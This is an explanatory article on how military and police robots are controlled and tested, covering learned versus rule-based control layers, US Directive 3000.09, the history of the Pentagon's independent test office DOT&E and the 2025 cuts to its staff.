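# Independent testing and layered control for military and police robots

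## What are these robots, and what do "deterministic" and "probabilistic" control mean?

Military and police robots are machines that do physical work in places where an army, a police force or a security firm would rather not send a person. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines a robot as any powered machine that acts under direct human control, computer control or a mixture of the two. For decades, most of these robots were controlled directly by an operator who watched a screen and moved a joystick. Software now does more of the controlling, and much of it comes from machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following written instructions. This change raises the questions of who should test the machine before it goes near people, how they should test it, and whether a layer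 of simple fixed rules can keep the learned software within safe limits.

### The machines in use

The most familiar police robot is the bomb-disposal robot, a small tracked vehicle with cameras and an arm, which an officer drives from a safe distance. American police have also sent robots to talk to barricaded suspects, to enter dangerous places and, rarely, to kill (Har and Lauer, 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*). Four-legged robots carry cameras along patrol routes and climb stairs that would stop many wheeled machines. Small drones give officers a view from above.

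Armies are buying and testing heavier equipment. In 2026, the US Marine Corps signed its first production contract for autonomous ground vehicles, worth nearly $20 million and meant for air-defence units, according to *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production* (Williams, 2026). That November, *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) reported a live-fire demonstration that combined drone strikes, uncrewed ground vehicles and existing missile systems.

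Some drones can pick their own targets, and the oldest of them predate modern AI. Israel's Harpy has been able to find and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Hand-written rules can recognise a radar's signal, so a weapon can be autonomous without machine learning. The evidence for more recent cases is less clear. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's V2U drone, which appeared in February 2025, can perceive, select and attack targets with no operator, but this is one side's account of its enemy's weapon. Some analysts say the Turkish Kargu-2 drone attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data link to its operator. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes that it acted autonomously.

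### Who steers, and who decides to fire

These robots differ in which decisions a person still makes. With a remote-controlled robot, a person commands every movement. A semi-autonomous robot does part of the job alone and leaves the rest, or the final decision, to a person. An autonomous robot senses, decides and acts for some period without anyone steering it. Engineers also describe the human as "in the loop" if they must approve each decision, "on the loop" if they watch and can step in, and "out of the loop" if they do neither. For weapons, the distinction depends on who selects the target. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action.

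The clearest case of pure remote control came in 2016, when Dallas police killed a sniper who had shot dead five police officers and injured nine other people. During the standoff that followed the shooting, police sent in a robot carrying explosives and detonated them. Har and Lauer write that this made the Dallas police the first force to kill a suspect with a robot. The robot made no decisions itself, so anyone judging the killing has to judge the officers, and perhaps the reliability of a radio link and a detonator.

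DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a trial at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes four driverless off-road vehicles searching together. One climbed a hill, guided by satellite images, while the other three waited. Halfway up, it detected a possible target and stopped. Two more vehicles moved up in support, and a simulated rocket strike then hit a target about 300 yards away. In 商傳媒's *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, DARPA's Jason Gregory says that the robots do all the moving and detecting themselves but do not fire before a human gives the order. A demonstration like this shows that the sequence can work, but it does not measure how often the lead vehicle would mistake a farm cart for a target or fail to detect a tank.

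One machine can operate at two levels of autonomy at once. The Fort Knox vehicles were autonomous in their movement and semi-autonomous in their use of force. The level can also change while the hardware stays the same. Anduril, an American weapons company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator who supervises and can intervene, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each engagement. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act alone. This complicates testing. The Department of Defense wants testers to try a system with and without its operator, to try the handovers between operator and machine, and to see what happens when the system relies on a person to step in and nobody does.

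### From sensor to wheel

An invented robot will serve as the worked example from here on. It patrols a fenced site at 2 metres per second, a slow jog. Its brakes reduce its speed by 2 metres per second every second, and they engage 0.3 seconds after a sensor detects something. The robot therefore travels 0.6 metres before braking starts and another 1 metre while braking (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration), which makes 1.6 metres in all. The police version carries no weapon. The military version carries one with an interlock, a mechanism that blocks firing until a person has approved the shot. The robot's operating conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain, are the fenced site, the weather it may work in, the tasks it may do and the people it may meet.

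This robot is controlled in five steps. The first is sensing, in which cameras and a laser scanner turn light into numbers. Perception uses those numbers to estimate where the robot is and to describe its surroundings, such as "a person, six metres ahead, walking left". Planning selects a response, such as carrying on along the fence, going round the person or waiting. Motion control converts the plan into speed and steering commands many times a second. The last step is actuation, in which motors turn, brakes grip and, on the military version, the weapon could fire. The robot is then in a slightly different place, the sensors deliver new numbers, and the steps repeat.

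The Department of Defense describes the same cycle with an old military phrase, "observe, orient, decide, act", and warns that a delay or fault in one part can grow as it passes through the others. For example, if a position estimate arrives late, a planner that is working correctly can still steer the robot around a spot that a person has already left.

Robots usually use learned components for perception, because nobody has managed to write rules that describe how a person looks in every light and posture. The standard tool is a neural network, a long calculation whose numerical settings, called weights, come from training on examples. In the Department's example, a driverless ground vehicle uses machine learning to interpret its camera video, while its route planner could use complicated hand-written rules and a road database. A third component combines the two results and decides when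 to brake, steer or signal.

The Fort Knox vehicles came out of DARPA's RACER programme, which relies more on machine learning. DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026) describes a package of algorithms, datasets and neural networks that can be installed on any ground vehicle with suitable sensors. The software predicts what the ground is like where the sensors do not yet reach, much as a driver cresting a hill assumes that the road continues on the other side.

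Fixed rules tend to be used for low-level control, such as speed caps, braking logic and weapon interlocks. Four-legged robots are a partial exception, since many of them learn to walk by trial and error in simulation. A rule that looks fixed may also depend on a learned component. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, uses a restaurant robot as its running example. The robot must not exceed 0.8 metres per second or crash into people. A line of code can enforce the speed cap if the speedometer works. But if the robot relies on a trained network to detect people, the network's mistakes can cause it to crash into them.

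The learned layer is all the parts of the robot's control system whose behaviour comes from training data, and the rule-based layer is all the parts that follow fixed rules written by people. In layered control, the rule-based layer checks, limits or overrides the learned layer's output. Engineers call this runtime assurance when it involves monitoring the system as it runs and switching to a safe action before the system breaks a limit.

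### Specified or learned

People often call the rule-based layer "deterministic" and the learned layer "probabilistic". These terms are convenient but slightly misleading. In computer science, a program is deterministic if the same input always produces the same output, and most trained networks meet that definition. Engineers can freeze a network's weights once training ends, and the network will then return the same score each time it receives the same image, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware.

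Even a robot with no learned parts may behave differently from one run to the next. Chur and colleagues point to sensor noise, motors that respond a little differently each time, and software components that run in parallel at different rates, which can change the order in which messages arrive. Using repeatability to decide which parts are deterministic and which are probabilistic would therefore often mislabel them.

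For safety, the important difference between deterministic and probabilistic control is what people can know beforehand. Here, "deterministic" means that somebody specified the behaviour and somebody can check it in advance. Suppose the patrol robot has a rule that, at full speed, it must brake if the scanner reports anything closer than 1.6 metres. An engineer can work out what that rule does at every possible distance and find its gaps, such as the lack of any safety margin in the 1.6-metre threshold, before the robot moves.

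Engineers cannot check the network that finds people in the camera image against every possible picture. Even a tiny grey picture, 100 pixels by 100 with 256 shades, can take about 10 to the power 24,082 different forms. The network also contains no written description of "person" that they could read instead. So they show it pictures and count how many people it finds. If it finds 990 out of 1,000, they have learned something about how it performs on similar pictures, but much less about how it performs in fog or when a worker is lying under a truck. The learned layer is "probabilistic" in the sense that its behaviour comes from data, and people know how good it is only as a rate, for conditions like the ones they sampled. The network may well return the same wrong answer every time it gets the same image, but a moving camera hardly ever produces the same image twice, so the errors look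 random to the operator.

The rule-based layer can still be unsafe. If the laser passes through a glass door, the robot will follow its braking rule exactly and hit the door. Some uses of probability also fall outside the learned layer. The restaurant robot, for example, estimates its position by assigning probabilities to the places it might be. Programmers can write this kind of estimator by hand, and an engineer can then inspect each step, even though the estimator's answer is uncertain.

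Test results for a learned layer also go out of date, because they apply only to one set of weights. DARPA lists among RACER's achievements that engineers can now retrain a model for new terrain in a day instead of weeks. This is useful to commanders, but it means the network in a vehicle today may not be the one that passed testing last week. The problem is greatest for systems that keep learning while they operate, which the Department of Defense distinguishes from frozen ones, because they change during the test.

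Language models add randomness in a more literal sense. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, and the program around it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a robot uses such a model to turn a spoken order into a plan, the same order in the same situation can produce two different plans. Engineers can make the program always choose the most likely word, which makes the plans far more repeatable. But the plans still aren't specified in advance, because the model learned its behaviour from data, so engineers can only find out how often its plans are good by testing many of them.

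### Kinds of test

Testing never covers every case. Chur and colleagues adopt a standard definition of testing, in which a tester runs a program on a finite set of cases, chosen from a usually infinite number, and compares the results with what should have happened. A tester can learn a lot about a rule-based part from a few cases on either side of each limit, because the tester can read the rules to see what happens in between. A learned part has no such rules to read, so the tester can't fill in the gaps between cases this way.

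Verification means checking whether the machine meets its specification, for example whether the patrol robot, at full speed on dry concrete, stops within 1.6 metres. Validation means checking whether it does the job its users need, in the most realistic setting anyone can arrange. A robot can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, if the specification covers only people who are standing, a robot that meets it in full may still run into an electrician kneeling by a junction box.

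Developmental testing happens while engineers are still designing the system, to find faults while they are cheap to fix and to check progress against the specification. Operational testing puts the machine in the hands of typical users under realistic conditions, such as tired guards and bad weather, to see whether it works in its intended use. Traditionally, operational testing followed developmental testing. The Department of Defense now wants them to overlap and to continue after the machine enters service, because the software may change weekly or even daily.

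Testing is independent when the testers do not answer to the people who build the robot or want to field it, and their pay does not depend on its success. It can happen at any of these stages. Official usage can be looser. The Department addresses its guidebook mainly to "independent government test teams", who are independent of the manufacturer but work for the government buying the robot.

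## Why should someone other than the maker or the user test them?

The case for independent testing rests on three premises:

1. Learned components fail in situations that nobody tried.
2. The people who build a robot, and the people who want to field it, gain when it passes.
3. The people whom the robot could hurt did not choose the risk and cannot inspect the machine.

If all of this is true, someone who gains nothing from a pass should test the robot before it goes near those people. Failures in untried situations are a reason to test the robot, but a diligent maker could do that alone. The incentives give a reason to doubt that the maker will, and because those people haven't consented, that doubt concerns them too.

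### Failures that nobody tried

Armies publish little about how their learned systems fail, so the best public evidence comes from self-driving cars, whose operators must report crashes to the US road-safety regulator. Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who now directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, sorts the 2023 crashes into four groups in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026). In half of the crashes, another vehicle ran into the back of a self-driving car that had braked hard, possibly for an obstacle that did not exist. Another 33% followed unexpected actions by other road users, 10% happened because the car missed an object, and 7% because it planned badly.

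Cummings says researchers had long known that these cars could detect things that weren't there, so her claim that developers had anticipated only the missed objects and the bad plans is slightly too strong. But they didn't know how often these false detections would cause a crash until the cars were on real streets.

The percentages are shares of crashes, not crashes per mile, so they are easy to misread. Cummings compares the 50% with about 30% for human drivers. Suppose human drivers have ten crashes and are hit from behind in three of them. A computer that prevented four of the other seven crashes and changed nothing else would have six crashes, three of them from behind. Its share would be 50% even if it never braked for an obstacle that wasn't there.

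A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 illustrates the problem. A car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street at night and knocked her into the path of a self-driving car run by the company Cruise. The Cruise car detected her and braked hard but still hit her. It had no sensors underneath, so it lost track of her once she was under it. It then pulled over to the kerb, which would be sensible after most collisions, but she was still underneath and it dragged her about 20 feet.

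Aircraft have produced similar surprises. DARPA's dogfighting software beat a human pilot in simulation. But when engineers put it in a real plane, the test pilots on board kept switching it off because of the same novel manoeuvres that had excited its developers, according to Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

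People who failed to imagine a situation while designing a robot will probably fail to imagine it again while writing the tests. An outside team brings different assumptions, although it may overlook some of the same situations and will know the machine less well.

### Cummings's moratorium

Cummings is stricter about generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or plans. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, she asks governments to bar it from controlling, directing or guiding any weapon. Her main reason is that these models hallucinate, meaning they make things up and present them as fact. She doesn't think human supervision would solve this, because operators who receive a lot of false information under time pressure tend to accept whatever the machine recommends.

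Much of her evidence is old. She cites tests in which GPT-4 made successful plans in about 12% of attempts and found routes in 10% to 15%. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and far stronger models have replaced it, so those results are little guide to what a model could do in a robot today. Her argument that nobody can predict when a model will make something up still holds. It applies even to a model that is right 99.9% of the time, if nobody knows which situations it will get wrong.

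Cummings's 2026 paper describes banning AI in weapons as "not a practical strategy". The same techniques, she argues, run smart home devices and plan routes for airliners. This position is consistent with her moratorium, which covers only generative AI. She would lift the moratorium once researchers can predict hallucinations and developers have physical test ranges where a machine can meet realistic surprises under controlled conditions. In the 2026 paper, she asks for the same ranges, and for shared test protocols, for AI weapons in general. In both papers, test results decide what an army may field, and Cummings thinks generative AI is not yet ready even to be tested. She also thinks learned systems cannot mature without exposure to the real world, so her plan depends on expensive ranges that she describes as a missing piece.

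### Who gains from a pass

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the operational testing of major weapons. DOT&E has reported that these tests keep revealing serious problems that developmental tests missed, as well as problems that earlier tests had revealed but nobody had fixed.

Senator William Roth described the incentives in weapons testing at a Senate hearing in June 1983, in a statement reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019). He said that contractors, whose jobs and profits depended on production going ahead, sometimes ran the operational tests themselves and used skilled technicians instead of ordinary soldiers. Officers and Pentagon officials, he said, had their reputations at stake. Roth thought the wish to move fast was not all bad, provided someone independent checked the weapon.

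According to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, two weapons did most to persuade Congress. One was the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. The journalist James Fallows, in an account carried by Bunk, writes that American troops fought with a rifle their superiors knew would fail. Soldiers wrote home about it, their parents sent the letters to Congress, and a House subcommittee investigated. It concluded that the Army's failure to correct the ammunition "borders on criminal negligence", according to *The AR-15 … the M-16*. If Fallows is right, the M16 is an awkward argument for more tests, because officials already knew the rifle would fail. The soldiers needed a tester who could take bad results to someone willing to act on them.

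The other weapon was the Sergeant York, a radar-directed anti-aircraft gun made by Ford Aerospace. In *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (January 1983), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, called for proof of the gun's reliability before the Army ordered more. GAO later told Congress that the Army had to cancel a seven-month reliability test because the prototypes were not fit to test. *The Sergeant York gun* (Adam, 1987) warns that not all the stories told about the gun are necessarily true. In one of them, it swung its cannons towards a stand full of officers.

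The armed services already had testers who were separate from the developers, but each service's test agency reported to the head of that service, as the Department of Defense explained in its testing report for 1983. According to GAO's *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation*, decision-makers gave test results too little weight, and the summaries that reached Congress left out results and weaknesses. Congress therefore created DOT&E outside the services in 1983 and told its director to report to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. In the speech *Operational Test and Evaluation*, Pryor (1995), one of the senators who wrote the law, compared the old arrangement to students grading their own exams.

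The new office monitored the final tests of the Sergeant York, and its director, Jack Krings, found that the gun did not protect friendly forces adequately in simulated combat, Time reported. The Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, cancelled the gun in August 1985, after the Pentagon had spent $1.9 billion on it. Ford Aerospace replied that the gun had met the Army's contract specification, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). Weinberger complained that the cannons could not reach Soviet helicopters carrying modern missiles, so the gun could have passed verification, as the company claimed, and still failed validation.

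The Army thought the final test was unfair because pilots playing the enemy could hover up to six kilometres from their targets. It said real Soviet pilots would not hit anything from that distance in cloudy, hilly Europe. Pentagon officials overruled the Army, Stars and Stripes (1985) reported. Whoever chooses the test conditions can strongly influence the result, and independent testers can also choose badly.

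GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) found that when the Army tested the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier, it set conditions that made the vehicle look less vulnerable. The official who monitored the tests reported that the Army had avoided a catastrophic loss by aiming shots away from critical areas. Congress responded in 1986 by requiring live-fire tests, in which testers fire real munitions at a vehicle carrying its fuel and ammunition. According to GAO's *Live Fire Testing* (1987), the Pentagon had often bought weapons based on computer estimates, with little or no such testing. The first full tests had already produced several results that nobody had predicted.

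GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) examined 13 weapons to see what difference DOT&E had made. The office consistently asked for more testing and the services for less. The Army made more than 50 design changes to its Javelin anti-tank missile and thought technical tests were enough to show it was still fit for combat. DOT&E insisted on another operational test, in which soldiers carried the missiles a realistic distance before firing them. Some missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because of a badly designed wiring harness.

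DOT&E also disagreed with Army testers about the M1A2 tank. It found the tank unsafe because the turret moved without a command and a machine gun fired unintentionally. The faults recurred in a second round of tests, and engineers had to change the design again to remove them. People fear similar faults in armed robots, and these occurred in an early-1990s tank with its crew inside.

GAO was not neutral. It had supported the 1983 bill, and it addressed the 1997 report to two senators who had helped write the law. But bias does not easily explain a missile that failed to leave its tube. GAO also noted that the Pentagon approved the M1A2 for full production even though DOT&E had reported that the tank was unsuitable. An independent tester can therefore expose a fault without being able to stop production.

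Independent testers have incentives of their own. GAO notes that programme managers have to balance performance, cost and schedule, while DOT&E's only objective is the operational testing of performance. Such an office gets the blame for a missed fault but suffers little from a delay, so it will probably ask for too many tests. That is a reason to have someone else weigh its advice against cost and time, as the Pentagon does.

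Legal liability might make manufacturers more careful, but it is weak in war. Cummings points out in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the United States protects weapons manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents. She would end that protection, especially for autonomous weapons.

### The people who carry the risk

A buyer might hire an outside tester just to avoid wasting money, but bystanders also have something to lose. The woman in San Francisco had not agreed to take part in a trial of self-driving cars. Cummings writes in her NeurIPS paper that the public "bears the brunt of testing" when states allow experimental cars on the road, and that nobody could justify fielding weapons on the same terms. A bystander near an armed patrol robot is in a worse position than a pedestrian near a self-driving car, because the robot's owner may keep even its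 operating conditions secret.

Soldiers accept danger when they enlist, but not equipment defects that testing could have found. Cummings told a conference that 36 fighter pilots died because of such defects in one three-year period of her Navy service, according to AFCEA's *Industry and Academia Emphasize Vital Role of T&E*. The figure is her recollection, with no breakdown of the accidents.

An army has stronger reasons to check that a weapon fires when its soldiers need it than to check how often it mistakes a civilian for a fighter. The official definitions reflect this. DOT&E evaluates whether a weapon is "effective", meaning that it accomplishes its mission, and whether it is "suitable", for which the Pentagon lists nine factors, including safety, transportability and maintainability. Even a fully independent office could evaluate both without measuring how often the weapon mistakes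 civilians for fighters.

People exposed to a robot haven't consented to the risk, so someone with no stake in the answer should check whether the robot is safer than whatever it replaces. Cummings proposed a similar standard in 2019, under which an autonomous weapon would have to perform better than people do in similar circumstances. Requiring zero risk would be too strict, because nobody asks passers-by whether they consent to an armed officer on the street, and a robot that replaces a frightened officer might make a suspect safer.

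### What independence consists of

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification and validation, describes three kinds of independence. Technical independence means the testers had no part in building the system and judge for themselves how it might fail. Managerial independence means they choose what to test and when, and can report their findings without the developer's permission. Financial independence means they control their own budget, so nobody can stop an unwelcome test by cutting its funding.

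Testers can have one kind of independence without the others. Suppose the maker of the patrol robot hires a university laboratory whose engineers have never worked on it. The laboratory is technically independent, but it has no managerial independence if the maker rules out testing the robot in fog or can keep the report private. Its financial independence is also doubtful if it hopes for another contract next year.

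Under *10 USC 139*, DOT&E is independent of the Pentagon's head of weapons buying, and its director can take views directly to the Secretary of Defense without any other official's approval. Independent funding has been harder to secure. Roth complained in 1983 that the Pentagon's head of testing had to get funds through the official responsible for buying weapons. The officials who ran the first live-fire tests had no budget for vehicles to shoot at, and GAO found that they spent much of their time competing for vehicles. Acquisition Talk proposes that the Pentagon pay for tests from a general fund, because programme managers who have to use their own development money have a reason to test less.

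Technical independence can depend on who handles the data. In tests of a radar upgrade for the E-3 surveillance aircraft, DOT&E insisted that service staff learn to run the contractor's data-extraction system so that the contractor would not process its own test results.

An office like DOT&E belongs to the department that buys the weapons, but it sits outside the chain of command of the people who develop them. It can read secret files and use military ranges, but the department or Congress can shrink it. In 1995 a House committee recommended abolishing DOT&E. The office's defenders quoted Dick Cheney, the defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, who had said that independent testing saved more lives in that war than perhaps any other initiative. The office survived, but the Pentagon cut its staff by more than half in 2025. A university or a private laboratory is harder for the buyer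 to punish, but it can test only what someone gives it access to.

### The case against

The oldest objection is that delay in war kills people. Suppose a robot would save two soldiers a month and a test takes three months, so six soldiers die because of the wait. If there is a one-in-five chance that the robot has a fault that the test would find and that would otherwise kill 40 people before anyone fixed it, testing prevents eight deaths on average, more than the wait causes. If the fault would kill only 20 people, testing prevents four, and the army should field the robot now. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the disagreement depends on how likely a serious fault is and how much harm it does before someone corrects it. An army can limit that harm by fielding ten robots before it fields a thousand.

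Independent testing seems to cause fewer serious disputes than its critics suggest, at least in peacetime. DOT&E oversaw 454 programmes between 2010 and 2014, and military officials named 42 that had a significant dispute with it, according to GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015). GAO studied ten of these in depth and found DOT&E's concerns valid in every one, though officials thought some of the tests went further than necessary. Two of the disputes, over a destroyer and the F-35 fighter, added hundreds of millions of dollars in costs. The study does not show how much time the undisputed tests took, and it does not cover a country fighting for survival.

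A newer objection is that software changes faster than anyone can test it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects updates within "hours and days, not months and years". Air & Space Forces Magazine reports his suggestion that, in wartime, specially qualified people could test updates within the fighting unit instead of sending them to a central facility. This would solve the speed problem but make testing less independent, because the tester might answer to a commander who wants the update immediately. To protect the tester's independence, the tester could report to a separate test agency and run tests that the agency wrote in advance and the unit cannot change. Shanahan does not think urgency justifies skipping tests. He warns that rushing to beat China could mean discovering on the battlefield that the systems don't work.

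Secrecy is a stronger reason to exclude outside testers than to reject independent testing. An army can't let every university examine its target-recognition software, since an enemy could exploit what the software fails to recognize. But people with security clearances can be independent, and their findings can be published in edited form. GAO's 1987 report on live-fire testing, for example, was an unclassified version of a secret one. Secrecy can also shut out the people who are meant to provide oversight. The Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* warns that new Pentagon rules will probably prevent Congress from getting the test data it needs.

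Independent testers may also lack the skills. Cummings wrote in 2019 that engineers do not know how to predict when a vision system will misidentify something. If so, the maker's engineers can't predict it either, and there is little reason to trust their approval more than an outsider's. Makers have some advantages, because they hold the training data and have watched the robot fail in the workshop. An outside team needs that information and people who understand it. The US Air Force's test pilot school has started a course on testing AI with Stanford University, which suggests that governments can train such people if they pay for it.

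The last objection is that testing may lend legitimacy to machines that should not exist. The Stop Killer Robots campaign and Human Rights Watch want a treaty that bans weapons that work without meaningful human control, as well as autonomous weapons that target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to regulate the rest. For many of these critics, a machine that decides to kill a person violates that person's dignity even when it picks the right target, so a good test score does not answer their objection. They have some reason to worry that governments will use such scores to help justify the weapons. The US government's AI commission (NSCAI) concluded in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* that "properly designed and tested" autonomous weapons can be lawful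 if a human commander or operator authorises their use.

Cummings replies that human control is often an illusion. In 1994, American fighter pilots mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. In 1999, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because people had supplied and approved the wrong coordinates. She argues that armies would be obliged to use a certified weapon if it made fewer mistakes than people. This is a good answer to people who oppose autonomous weapons because they make errors, but neither her argument nor any test could answer the objection that a machine should never make the decision at all.

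Still, supporters of a ban have a use for independent testers, because a treaty against unpredictable weapons would require someone to determine which weapons are unpredictable, and manufacturers would have a strong incentive to say that theirs are not.

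## Who tests military robots before they are used?

In the United States, the company that builds a military robot tests it first. The armed service buying it then tests it during development and again with ordinary troops. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, oversees the troop trials for programmes on its list, and three senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A small robot can enter use without review by DOT&E or the senior officials, in which case the service buying it also decides whether it works.

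### From the factory to the field

Suppose the army buys the armed version of the patrol robot. Its maker measures the stopping distance, tests the interlock and runs the camera network on stored images, mostly to show that the machine meets the terms of the contract.

Government engineers then run developmental tests, usually on a military range. They repeat some of the maker's measurements and look for faults in conditions the maker did not try. The programme office buying the robot generally pays for these tests and sets the schedule.

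In the operational tests, guards who had no part in the design use the robot on a site like the one it will patrol, while other soldiers play intruders. Each service still runs these tests through its own agency, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, which answers to the service's leaders. DOT&E rarely runs a test itself. It approves the test plan, sends observers and writes its own assessment.

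DOT&E has the most power over "major" programmes, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop or billions to buy. By law, a major weapon cannot enter full production until its initial operational testing is complete. DOT&E oversees a programme as small as the Marine Corps's contract for autonomous ground vehicles only if someone adds it to the office's oversight list.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires of testing

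The main American rules for autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including non-lethal ones, but not unarmed robots. An unarmed patrol robot could still run over a soldier, but only the military's general safety rules apply to it.

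The directive's testing duties apply to every weapon it covers, however the military buys the weapon and whether or not DOT&E oversees it. The services must verify the hardware and software and then run realistic developmental and operational tests. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and weaknesses to cyberattack, and establish that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts to it. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended has to break off or get further instructions from its operator. Testers of the patrol robot would therefore need to count the intruders it finds, bring in people who try to fool its camera, and run a trial in which an intruder runs out through the gate.

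For weapons that use AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data to correct bad behaviour discovered in use. Because every correction produces a new version, the directive requires the services to test any changes made after the first operational test and to make sure that the critical safety features still work.

The directive is much less clear about how good the results must be. In the 2012 version, testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while in the 2023 version they will "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons do so. Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, calls this a softer requirement. The new wording is also more accurate, since no finite set of tests could ensure that a weapon will work as expected. However, the directive's section on testing still uses "ensure".

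The lack of a numerical limit on failures matters more. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. It adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging anything, which is reasonable, because a weapon that never fires is useless. The Pentagon's head of research and engineering is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains none. Two honest testers could both see the patrol robot pick out the wrong person three times in 1,000 and disagree on whether it passed.

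### Which weapons need senior approval

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both decisions. The third official is the head of research and engineering for the first decision and the head of weapons buying for the second. Before fielding, the officials must verify that testers assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, that trained operators can understand its controls and switch it off, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

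The three officials who vote read test results but do not produce them. DOT&E sits on the working group that supports them but has no vote. One of the three is responsible for buying weapons, but all three must agree, so either of the others can stop a weapon that the buyer wants. However, all three belong to the department that wants to field it.

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from this review:

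- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or mass attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target only objects
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, under the same two conditions
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as some kinds of electronic attack, against objects

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is the broadest. The patrol robot's interlock makes it semi-autonomous as long as the guard really chooses the target, so it needs no senior review. The same is probably true of an armed version of the Fort Knox vehicles. But if the guard approves almost everything the robot suggests, as Cummings fears operators under pressure will, the learned layer is in practice choosing the targets. Such a robot must still undergo the ordinary testing, and testers could measure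 how often guards catch its mistakes.

If the army removed the guard's approval, the robot would need the review. The exemption for defending a base would not apply, because it does not cover weapons that target people, and the robot's targets would be human intruders. The exemption could apply to a gun that shoots down drones attacking the same base.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) exempted a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle from the review only if the weapon would not start choosing its own targets when it lost contact with its operator. The 2023 list of exemptions omits that condition. A weapon designed to keep operating alone when its radio link is jammed would still need the review, because it would have an autonomous mode. But the newer wording gives less protection against a weapon that does this by accident, because it depends on what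 the weapon is "intended" to do.

A weapon that has passed review needs a new one if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The directive gives no measure of "substantially", so each time engineers retrained the patrol robot's camera network, someone in the programme would have to judge whether the robot had changed enough since its approval to need another review.

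The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review when a military need is urgent. Under the 2012 text, the waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 text drops that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews. The waiver does not cover the testing duties, so urgently needed weapons should still be tested. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to report each waiver to Congress, with its reasons and expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

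Human Rights Watch (2023) called the reissued directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. The directive's testing rules are fairly demanding, but the services do most of the testing themselves, and the one office in a position to check them has lost most of its staff.

### What happened to the test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Navy CRF's *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on 30 June 2026, examined the effects of this order.

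Published figures for the cut differ, mostly because they count different things. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that the office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, and that the order reduced the 126 to 30. Military Times reported that the number had risen to 45 by September 2025, and GAO's table shows the same total in January 2026. That table lists only 89 posts for May 2025, but it breaks them down by the office's present branches. The missing 37 may have belonged to two branches that the reorganisation abolished.

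The cuts fell heavily on the people who would know most about ground robots. The land warfare branch went from 19 posts to 4 and had only 5 by January 2026. The branch that tests cyber defences went from 10 posts to 5, then back up to 9. One of the two abolished branches had handled emerging technologies, strategic initiatives and policy.

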